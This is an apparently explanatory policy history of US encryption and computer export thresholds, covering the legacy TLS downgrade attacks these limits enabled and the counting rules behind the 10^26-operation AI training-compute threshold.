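The 40-bit limit was 37 months old when programmers first broke a 40-bit key. But 56-bit keys had already been broken by the time companies became free to export 56-bit products without conditions. Volunteers had broken one 18 months earlier, and five months earlier Deep Crack had done it in under three days. A foreign customer who bought newly legal 56-bit software in early 1999 got encryption that a $250,000 machine could break in about a week.

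These lags are measured from public demonstrations, so they understate how long the keys had been weak. In January 1996, nearly three years before the government released DES from export limits, Blaze and colleagues warned that a corporate department could break DES with custom chips.

### Whether the limit was meant to be breakable

Many people at the time suspected that the government had chosen a key length its own agencies could break, rather than one meant to provide adequate protection. On this view, the limit became pointless once everyone else could break it too. Eugene Spafford, a computer security specialist at Purdue University, made a version of this argument as soon as the 40-bit agreement appeared. Garfinkel quoted him as saying that the NSA either wanted encryption to be difficult or expensive to use or had approved "something that they know how to break".

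Official documents support the general idea. The National Research Council concluded, after talking to senior officials, that export controls on encryption were ultimately meant to keep strong products away from people whose messages US intelligence might want to read. The key-recovery rule allowed longer keys in return for a promise to build systems that officials could unlock. The 1995 proposal for 64-bit products is stronger evidence. It would have made copies of the keys available to officials, so key length should hardly have mattered, yet the administration insisted on a 64-bit cap. According to the Council, the administration wanted the cap because foreign users might get around the key-copying feature. The cap would be useful then only if it left officials some other way to read the messages.

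There is less evidence about why the limit was set at 40 bits. The committee looked for an analytical basis and found none, although 13 of its 16 members had security clearances. It thought the figure was most likely a political compromise. It also objected that no approved level could satisfy buyers if people assume the NSA can break whatever it approves. That is a fair point about negotiations, but it does not show that the assumption was false.

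Blaze and colleagues estimated that in late 1995 a key needed 55 bits to keep out a small business and 75 to keep out an intelligence agency. To let the agency in but keep the small business out, a legal limit had to fall between those lengths. Forty bits was already far below that range, and 56 was just inside it, though a corporate department could also break a 56-bit key. Faster computers raise both ends of the range at the same rate, so a fixed limit eventually falls below it.

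If this was the purpose, it helps to explain the long lags. When computers get faster and the limit stays fixed, an agency that wants to read intercepted messages benefits, and users' messages become less secure. Raising the limit immediately makes the agency's work harder. The committee accepted that wide use of 56-bit DES abroad would probably leave US intelligence with fewer messages it could decrypt.

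The January 2000 rule fits the theory less neatly. Nobody can try every possible 128-bit key, so the government had given up on keeping exported keys short enough to break, rather than just raising the limit. It kept the technical review before export and the licences for many sales to foreign governments. The review also let the US government learn in detail what companies were selling, a purpose the National Research Council had identified in 1996.

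### Export-grade encryption after 2000

Once longer keys were legal, a company could use them in its next release. But web browsers and servers have to connect to older software, and the protocols for secure web connections already included weak modes for export.

When a browser connects to a secure server, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. SSL, Netscape's original system of 1995, and TLS, the standard that followed it in 1999, both worked this way. The export modes in TLS, which have "EXPORT" in their names, include some that use RC4 or RC2 with 40-bit keys, as in the 1992 agreement, and others that use a version of DES cut down to 40 bits. The National Research Council had recommended this sort of negotiation in 1996 to make it easier to move from DES to its successor, but attackers could also use the negotiation to move a connection back to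 the weak modes.

*The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* (Heninger and Halderman, 2016) reports that 36.7% of the 14 million sites with browser-trusted certificates, or about five million, still supported export modes in March 2015. The rule that made those modes unnecessary was 15 years old by then. Administrators could assume that supporting them did no harm, since no modern browser would request an export mode.

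The FREAK attack, which Beurdouche and colleagues published that year, showed that a browser did not have to ask. It exploits the other half of the 1992 agreement, the 512-bit limit on public keys, and works as follows:

1. An attacker who controls part of the network between browser and server intercepts the browser's opening message and replaces its request for normal encryption with a request for the export mode.
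2. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit public key. The attacker alters the reply so that it appears to agree to normal encryption.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the short key, although it never asked for one, and uses it to send the secret from which both sides will derive their encryption keys.
4. The attacker splits the 512-bit number into its two prime factors, which reveals the server's temporary private key. With that key the attacker can read the secret and forge the messages that would otherwise expose the tampering.

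Factoring a 512-bit number takes far less work than trying every possible 512-bit number, so public keys have to be much longer than the keys of a cipher like DES. In 1999, researchers needed seven months and hundreds of computers to factor a 512-bit number. Heninger and Halderman give times for a computing cluster that add up to less than six hours, with 2,400 processor cores working on the largest step. An attacker couldn't wait six hours in the middle of a connection, but many servers created their "temporary" key only when the software started and reused it for hours, weeks or even months, so the attacker could factor it in advance. The browser error affected Safari, Chrome, Internet Explorer and several others.

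Logjam, published by Adrian and colleagues in May 2015, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. In the export mode of Diffie-Hellman, the server uses a 512-bit prime number. This time the flaw was in the TLS standard itself. The server does not sign its choice of method, so the browser cannot detect that an attacker has changed it. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those with secure connections supported the export mode.

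The DROWN attack followed in March 2016. Aviram and colleagues exploited servers that still accepted SSL version 2, from 1995, including its 40-bit export ciphers. An attacker could send such a server altered copies of a recorded message, break the 40-bit keys used in its replies, and gradually work out the secret protecting a modern connection. This worked even if the modern connection used a 2,048-bit public key, as long as both versions used the same public key. Aviram and colleagues decrypted a connection with a 2,048-bit key in under eight hours, using $440 of rented computing.

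Heninger and Halderman put the share of popular sites open to attack at 10% for FREAK, 8% for Logjam and 25% for DROWN. The FREAK figure is much lower than 36.7% because it covers only popular sites, and an attacker using FREAK also needed a visitor with a faulty browser. Once the attacks were public, the old modes disappeared quickly. Browser makers fixed the error behind FREAK, and by June 2016 only about 2% of trusted sites still supported the export mode it had used, which administrators could have switched off at any time since 2000.

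Export limits also left a weakness in mobile phones that was harder to see. GEA-1, a cipher from 1998, protected data sent over GPRS, an early mobile internet service. It has a 64-bit key, but in 2021 Beierle and colleagues showed that the cipher's strength is closer to 40 bits. GEA-1 loads the key into three internal registers in a way that leaves two of them with only 2^40 possible combined states instead of 2^64. An attacker who knows a little of the unencrypted data can search those states and recover the key. Beierle and colleagues found that randomly chosen registers of this kind almost never have this weakness. ETSI, the European standards body responsible for the cipher, then confirmed that export rules had limited its strength. A buyer who compared key lengths would have thought GEA-1 stronger than DES, and phones released as late as 2018 still supported it.

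### The 56-bit line in the control list

The 56-bit figure is also still in the law. In the May 2015 Commerce Control List, which Heninger and Halderman quote, the main entry for encryption covers products with a key length "in excess of 56-bits" and sets the threshold for public keys at 512 bits.

The 56-bit threshold has stayed the same, but it has changed from a permitted maximum to a trigger for controls. In early 1999, a company generally needed a licence to sell a 128-bit product to an ordinary foreign business, so it had good reason to stop at 56 bits. Since 2000, it has been able to sell the same product after a review, and has had no reason to weaken it.

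Later rules eased the requirements tied to key length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most countries without a licence, after a 30-day review. For mass-market products with shorter keys, and for other products with keys of up to 56 bits, companies only had to notify the agency. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) removed that notification. It also abolished the special permission for key-recovery products as obsolete, nearly ten years after the government stopped asking companies for key-recovery plans.

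The 56-bit trigger now does little to distinguish between products. The current US encryption standard has keys of at least 128 bits, so almost any product with up-to-date encryption exceeds the limit, and nobody should use a product below it to protect a secret. Officials have dealt with this mainly by exempting certain kinds of product. The 2002 rule exempted mass-market devices whose only relevant encryption was for short-range wireless links such as Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The 2008 rule exempted more wireless devices, as well as products in which encryption is only "ancillary". It also raised several other technical limits to reflect advances in technology, but left the 56-bit limit unchanged.

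## Computer export limits: a threshold that was raised again and again

While the 56-bit figure stayed in the encryption entry, officials kept raising the threshold for fast computers on the same control list. Between 1994 and January 2002 they raised it seven times, from 195 million operations a second to 190,000 million. Companies needed a licence to send a computer above the threshold to certain countries. The US government wanted control over these machines because they help people design nuclear weapons, break codes and detect submarines.

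Under a 1984 accord, the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, jointly controlled the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name, with no published speed threshold. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the US government, reports that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with the threshold of 195 million operations a second. Makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, soon found that the rules treated them as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited one of these companies, Silicon Graphics, in early 1993, an employee asked for the limit to be raised because the company's workstations already exceeded it.

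### Two measures of speed

Until 2006 the rules measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated it from the hardware specifications, mainly how fast each processing element ran and how many bits it handled at a time. The Western governments that adopted the measure in 1990 did not want ratings to depend on software, so exporters did not have to run a test program.

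The simplicity had a cost. Two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in memory, or in how fast their processors exchanged data, and so in what they could do. In December 1997 a group of officials, manufacturers and academics found that the performance of real machines varied by a factor of two relative to their ratings, as GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

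In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced this measure with Adjusted Peak Performance, in weighted teraflops (WT). It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long, in trillions per second, and multiplies each processor's peak rate R by a weight W:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

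The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with a peak of 10 trillion operations a second therefore rates 9 WT with vector processors and 3 WT without them. According to GAO (2006), the President told Congress that the new formula was better at separating special-order machines from off-the-shelf ones.

### How fast the limit rose

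The table gives the main limits. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers, and the figures from then on are for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India. The figures up to 2002 come from GAO's reports and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

| Announced or published | Limit | Increase | Notes |
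|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 MTOPS | | Agreed with Japan in 1991 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7 times | The US had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7 times | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 times | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6 times | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4 times | Military and civilian limits merged |
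| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3 times | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times | In force from March |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | | New measure |
| January 2025 | 70 WT | 93 times | Figure in the control list, after several increases |

The threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS in just under ten years, which is 9.9 doublings, or one a year on average. It then rose from 0.75 to 70 WT in nearly nineteen years, which is 6.5 doublings, or about one every three years. The two sets of figures do not form one continuous series, because the conversion between the units depends on the design of the machine.

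The limit rose very unevenly, staying at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then increasing 27-fold in two and a half. Over the whole decade, it grew faster than the rule of thumb that computer speed doubles every 18 months, partly because officials changed their idea of an ordinary computer. In August 2000 they set the limit just above 26,000 MTOPS, the speed of an eight-processor machine they expected to be widely available within months. In January 2002 they set it at the level of a 32-processor server. Of the nearly three doublings in speed between those two machines, two came from having four times as many processors and the rest from faster processors.

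### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether to limit computer exports and where to set the limit. They argued that controls make sense only if some important military problems require fast computers, some countries of concern are capable of using them for those problems, and it is possible to keep such computers from those countries. The first and last conditions put bounds on where the limit can be set.

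The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that governments cannot realistically control. Goodman and colleagues called a machine uncontrollable if it was small, sold in large numbers and passed through dealers, so that the manufacturer did not know where it ended up. They also took into account computers that countries of concern could build themselves, but in 1995 Western products set the bound. A limit below it costs exporters time and money and keeps nothing from anyone determined to buy. (The open-weight floor of January 2025 rests on similar reasoning.)

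The upper bound is the speed needed for the least demanding of the remaining military uses. To find it, Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did such work to name the smallest computer they could manage with, then looked up its rating. A limit above that speed would leave the computers needed for the work uncontrolled.

In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. Most of the roughly 600 military research and testing tasks they looked at needed less than 1,000, so export rules could no longer stop them. The same was true of designing a basic nuclear weapon. Above the lower bound, one group of uses started at about 7,000 MTOPS, including processing radar images and developing acoustic sensors. Another started at about 10,000, including forecasting weather well enough to plan military operations.

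A sensible limit in 1995 therefore lay between 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS, so the limit then in force, 1,500, was far too low. Goodman and colleagues saw little military reason to prefer the bottom of the range to the top, because very few uses fell in between. A limit at the top would also last longer. The administration chose 7,000 for civilian buyers but kept 2,000 for military ones.

But the lower bound was moving. Goodman and colleagues expected it to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, above the 7,000 that the radar and sensor work needed. Once the bounds cross, no limit can protect that work, because a limit of 7,000 would be unenforceable and one of 7,500 would allow the export of machines that could do it. The government then has to give up on protecting those uses and look for more demanding ones. The group of uses that needed 10,000 MTOPS left a new range for the limit, from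 7,500 to 10,000. But the lower bound was due to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, and if no important use needed more than that by then, there would be no reason to have a limit.

Goodman and colleagues did not think this was inevitable, since faster computers also make new military uses possible. But they expected the controls to become much weaker, and recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year. The government instead left the civilian limit at 7,000 MTOPS until July 1999, though Goodman and colleagues had expected it to be too low at least two years earlier.

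The upper bound can move too, because better algorithms tend to lower the minimum computing power that an existing use needs. Goodman and colleagues had measured only American practice, and acknowledged that scientists in countries with poor hardware might have found ways to do the same work with less computing power.

The lower bound also depends on a judgement about when a product becomes uncontrollable. Goodman and colleagues assumed this happened two years after launch, when manufacturers had often made 70% to 90% of their sales. If it took only one year, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would start to go out of date in 1996 instead of 1997.

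GAO disputed the lower bound more directly. Its *Export Controls*, testimony to Congress summarising a September 1998 report, concluded that third-tier countries could not freely obtain computers above even 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in those countries to foreign competitors. These findings weaken the claim that a strict limit would only shift sales to foreign companies. They don't quite contradict Goodman and colleagues, who were asking whether anyone could keep track of the machines, including American ones, once dealers were selling them by the thousand.

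Governments have had trouble controlling even the machines above the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence requirement. In 1997, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer without a licence to a weapons research institute of the Chinese army. The Sun computer went back to the United States. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

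### Notice periods

In November 1997 Congress passed a defence act that made the limits harder to change. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, even if it was below the licence limit. If the Departments of Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting six months.

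Computers improved too quickly for the six-month wait before each new notification level took effect. In July 1999 the administration announced a level of 6,500 MTOPS. When the waiting period ended, on 1 February 2000, it announced the next level, 12,500. That level took effect on 14 August, and sixteen days later the President announced 28,000. For the next six months, a company could sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a Russian business without a licence but had to notify the government first, because the 12,500 level still applied.

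In October 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days. In January 2001 President Clinton recommended that Congress repeal the requirements, arguing that no meaningful standard for controlling computers remained. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Supporters of the requirements could point out that the wait gave Congress its only chance to examine an increase before it took full effect.

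Later delays came more from the executive branch and its foreign partners than from the waiting period. In December 2009 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to raise the limit. The President's report reached Congress on 7 February 2011 and the rule came out on 24 June, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011). Of the eighteen months between the agreement and the rule, fourteen passed before Congress received the report. The increase agreed in December 2015 took less time. The President reported on 1 June 2016, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) followed in September.

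### Justifications for the increases

The 1997 act required each of the President's reports to address whether other countries could supply computers up to the new limit, every significant military use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on US security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate.

Officials could have consulted *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, on military uses. It identified 172 military applications run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report of August 2000, which raised the limit to 28,000 MTOPS, mentioned 22. GAO counted 47 applications between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS alone, the range that the increase released.

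The increase to 190,000 MTOPS relied on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. The President's report said that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. GAO staff contacted all ten, and *Export Controls* (2002) reports that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The others planned to start later or not at all, and a market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Commerce had relied on what the industry told it, and senior officials said they lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. By the standard of Goodman and colleagues, the new limit was well above the lower bound, so the government had released machines it could still have controlled.

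Exporters also had little to gain from the increase. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and approved 15.

Commerce replied that it had reviewed the limit thoroughly, consulted other agencies and foreign partners, and analysed the world market, but it gave GAO no documentation of the analysis. Defense officials doubted that anyone could draw up a complete list of military uses, or that such a list would be worth having. They also said the administration had based the figure on the market and on what it believed it could control, rather than on what the military could do with the computers. Officials were therefore considering only the lower bound. That was defensible if the bounds had already crossed, and the Defense Department's figures suggest that they nearly had, since computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98%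 of its needs. But the same figures could also mean that the increase lifted controls on nearly everything worth protecting. Choosing between these readings required knowing which machines were uncontrollable, and GAO had pointed out in 2000 that neither law nor regulation defined the term.

### Clusters of ordinary machines

The limit applied to each computer, so a buyer could stay under it by linking many small computers into a cluster. By May 1999 people had used parts anyone could buy to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of August 2000. GAO concluded in 2000 that the control system was ineffective, and that raising the limit would not help because MTOPS could not measure clusters properly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

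But a cluster is not always a good substitute for a single fast computer. It works well on problems that divide into independent parts, such as key search, but badly when the processors must constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines.

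In 2002 the State Department argued that clusters had made fast computing impossible to control, so the high limit did no harm. GAO answered that countries of concern had struggled to build good clusters, and that the new limit would spare them the effort. This was a shift from 2000, when GAO had emphasised how much a cluster could do. The two positions are compatible if clusters were good enough for some military work but not the rest, as Goodman and colleagues believed. A single speed limit could not reflect this difference, though a rule written around particular uses might have.

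Some people defended MTOPS as a flawed measure that at least gave exporters and officials a common standard. Adjusted Peak Performance kept that advantage, but it still describes a machine by a single speed. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (June 2006) found that the President's report introducing the new measure did not fully address the law's requirements.

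### AI chips designed to the limit

Computer makers had mostly waited for their limit to rise, but chip makers redesigned their products to fit under theirs. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing speed and one, 600 gigabytes a second, for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the data-exchange threshold and relied on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. Nvidia responded with another chip for China, the H20. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H20 marked the upper limit of what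 Chinese firms could legally buy until the US government allowed sales of the H200, by one estimate six times as powerful. The chip limits have also begun to catch general-purpose processors, a problem that workstation makers had in the early 1990s. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that this could cost American designers of such processors a significant share of their revenue.

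## What the 10^26-operation threshold counts

Limits on computers and chips depend on how fast a machine runs. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued by President Biden in October 2023, instead set a threshold based on the total number of operations used to train one AI model. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

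As Heim and Koessler explain, a company above either threshold had to tell the government about training that was planned or under way, how it protected the model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The order did not require the company to protect the weights or run the tests, though a company that reported doing neither would have looked irresponsible. By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations.

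In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security used the same number for a much stricter requirement. A new entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporters did not need the licence if the recipient was headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partner countries and territories and took specified security measures. For most other recipients, officials would presume that they should refuse a licence.

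President Trump revoked Biden's order days after the rule came out. In May 2025, just before exporters had to comply with the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule too. The number still appears in state laws and federal bills. The rule is still worth reading because it explains how to count operations, which the order did not.

### Why BIS chose 10^26

BIS defined the threshold by training compute, which it regarded as a reasonable proxy for performance until better measures became available. Because performing 10^26 operations required advanced chips, BIS could also extend the rule to models that foreign companies trained on chips made with US technology.

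BIS had two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations, and they resemble the two bounds that Goodman and colleagues had proposed for computers. The first concerned what governments can still control. Copies of models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered such models too, so BIS thought a licence requirement for them would be ineffective. The second concerned danger, because experts from across the government agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security.

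Goodman and colleagues had estimated their two bounds separately, but BIS put both at the same round number. BIS could check its claim about existing models, but its claim about the next generation was a forecast, which BIS supported in the rule with expert agreement rather than test results. BIS also acknowledged that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities".

Where a regulator sets the threshold also depends on how cautious it wants to be. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler placed the leading models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. They argue that a threshold of 10^26 makes sense if the regulator believes no existing model has worrying abilities, and that 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, makes sense if it already wants to supervise models like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

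BIS exempted open-weight models from the rule, judging that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks "for now". It said it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also excluded closed models less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold could rise as open models improved.

### From parameters to operations

To find out whether a model reaches the threshold, a developer adds up the operations used for pre-training and any later training, including fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Collecting and selecting the data does not count. The total covers every step of the training calculation, whatever the hardware, so it measures arithmetic rather than hours of chip time.

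BIS illustrates the count with a model that has a single layer, in which every input connects to every output. Each connection has one weight, so a layer with I inputs and O outputs has N = I × O weights. Training on one example goes as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the computer calculates the model's output. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations.
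2. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to reduce the error. For each weight it calculates how a change in that weight would affect the error, and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes a multiplication and an addition for every weight, so the backward pass takes 4N operations.
3. The two passes together take 6N operations. For a set of D training examples, the total is:

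operations = 6 × N × D

A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six weights. Training on one example takes 12 operations in the forward pass and 24 in the backward pass, so a thousand examples take 36,000.

The formula still gives a good estimate for a language model, which has many layers. N is then the model's total number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations. For a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, the estimate is too high unless N counts only those parameters.

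Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's training run used 38% as many operations as the US threshold and nearly four times as many as the European one. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

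Companies often train an open-weight model further and keep the result private. BIS let them do so without a licence as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the total if that was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, apparently by mistake.) The allowance would matter only for an open model that had itself taken more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A model the size of Llama took 3.8 × 10^25, so adding 2.5 × 10^25 would still leave it well below the 10^26 threshold.

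### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Counting only the operations used to train such a model directly would miss much of the computation behind it. Under that count, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a model that it never exports, have that model generate training data for a smaller one, and export the smaller one without a licence.

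BIS tried to prevent this with a rule that applies when more than 10% of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single generating model. The developer then also counts the operations used to generate the data and, if the generating model's weights are unpublished, the operations used to train that model.

Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 × 10^25 operations and spends a fifth of them on private text from an older model of its own. The older model has 600 billion parameters and took 7 × 10^25 operations to train. Writing text requires only forward passes, at about 2N operations a token, so the 3.3 trillion tokens that it wrote took about 0.4 × 10^25. The total then depends on what the company publishes and how much synthetic text it uses:

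| Case | Counted operations (× 10^25) | Total (× 10^25) |
|---|---|---|
| Text and older model both private | 4 + 0.4 + 7 | 11.4 |
| Older model's weights published | 4 + 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Synthetic text published | 4 | 4 |
| Synthetic text only 9% of training | 4 | 4 |

The company needs a licence only in the first case. The 10% cut-off is abrupt. Reducing the synthetic share from 11% to 9% would remove nearly two-thirds of the total, although the two versions of the model would probably be about equally capable.

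Further provisions prevent double counting. Different versions of a generating model count as one model. If several private models generated the text, the developer adds only the training operations of the one whose own training took the most. If one model helped to train two others, which then both helped to train a fourth, the first model's training operations count only once.

The rule can also require figures that a developer does not have. In a 2025 article with staff from Google DeepMind, the research group Epoch AI gives the example of phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Generating phi-4's synthetic data, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. If private text from GPT-4o had accounted for more than a tenth of the training, Microsoft would have had to add the number of operations OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not published.

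Other rules count less computation. Biden's order left out the computation used to generate synthetic data, according to Epoch AI. An explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act includes it, but does not mention training the model that generates the data.

### Training that is hard to count

Epoch AI estimates that pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so the details of later stages hardly affected the total. Those details matter more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

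BIS's rule covers reinforcement learning as a form of later training, but the formula does not fit it well because the model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it. Generating an attempt takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from it takes another 6N. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens of attempts and learns from half of them, generation takes 2 × 10^23 operations and learning takes 3 × 10^23. Including generation raises the total by two-thirds. Under the rule, all steps in the training process count, which suggests that generation does too, but BIS's example does not cover it.

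Even an accurate total counts every operation equally, however much it improves the model. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI model probably made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though o1 also spent longer on each answer. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, but Epoch AI estimates that the extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It expects that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little.

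In 2024, by contrast, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They argued that developers fine-tune a model many times, often after another company has released it, and would have to recalculate the total each time. They also noted that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. The first objection still holds, but the second has weakened. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In 2025 it also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would soon exceed pre-training compute.

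Distillation causes a problem similar to that of synthetic data. A small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", using the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token instead of finished text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. A full count would include the student's training, the teacher's training and the operations the teacher used to produce its probabilities. Epoch AI finds that current rules typically count only the student's training. BIS's provision on synthetic data could arguably cover the other two, if a teacher's probabilities are "data" it has generated, but the rule does not mention distillation.

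Reinforcement learning often also needs a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's attempts. To train one, a company may have to generate and grade millions of answers. Existing rules count none of this work, according to Epoch AI, although the quality of the scores strongly affects what the main model learns.

Developers also do a lot of training that doesn't contribute to the finished model. They run small experiments to choose settings, and sometimes abandon a large run or restart it from an earlier point. BIS's rule counts the operations used to train a particular model, which is most naturally read as excluding experiments and abandoned runs. Restarts are less clear, because the finished weights depend on the work done before the restart point but not on the work discarded after it.

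For many models, these uncertainties would not affect the outcome. Heim and Koessler argue that the exact method is not critical when the compute used for the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error in the count equals a little over two months of growth. But in the example above, the rule on synthetic data nearly tripled the total, which equals about nine months of growth.

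Regulators also depend on developers to report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to check the reported figures or confirm that a developer has disclosed all the relevant training. Companies that rent out computing power could confirm how much a customer used, but would not necessarily know which runs contributed to which model.

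### Compute thresholds in law in late 2026

The table lists the main general thresholds in force, enacted or before Congress.

| Law or bill | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks; testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents; strictest duties only for developers with revenue of $500 million or more | In force since 1 January 2026 |
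| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | A safety framework and incident reports | Enacted; amended in March 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 | A published safety framework and incident reports; licensed outside verifiers for the largest developers | Introduced in July 2026 and referred to two House committees |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the European threshold as in force. A model that exceeds it is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to show that it does not, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk.

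California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, explicitly counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. New York's law originally covered distilled models and applied only where the compute had cost at least $100 million. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording. Illinois has also enacted a law based on the other two, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as the first to require outside audits.

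California had also considered a cost test. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so the cost test would probably have been harder to meet. It would also have become harder over time, because $100 million buys more operations as chips improve. The revenue test in SB 53 depends instead on the company's size, so a large company still meets it when training gets cheaper.

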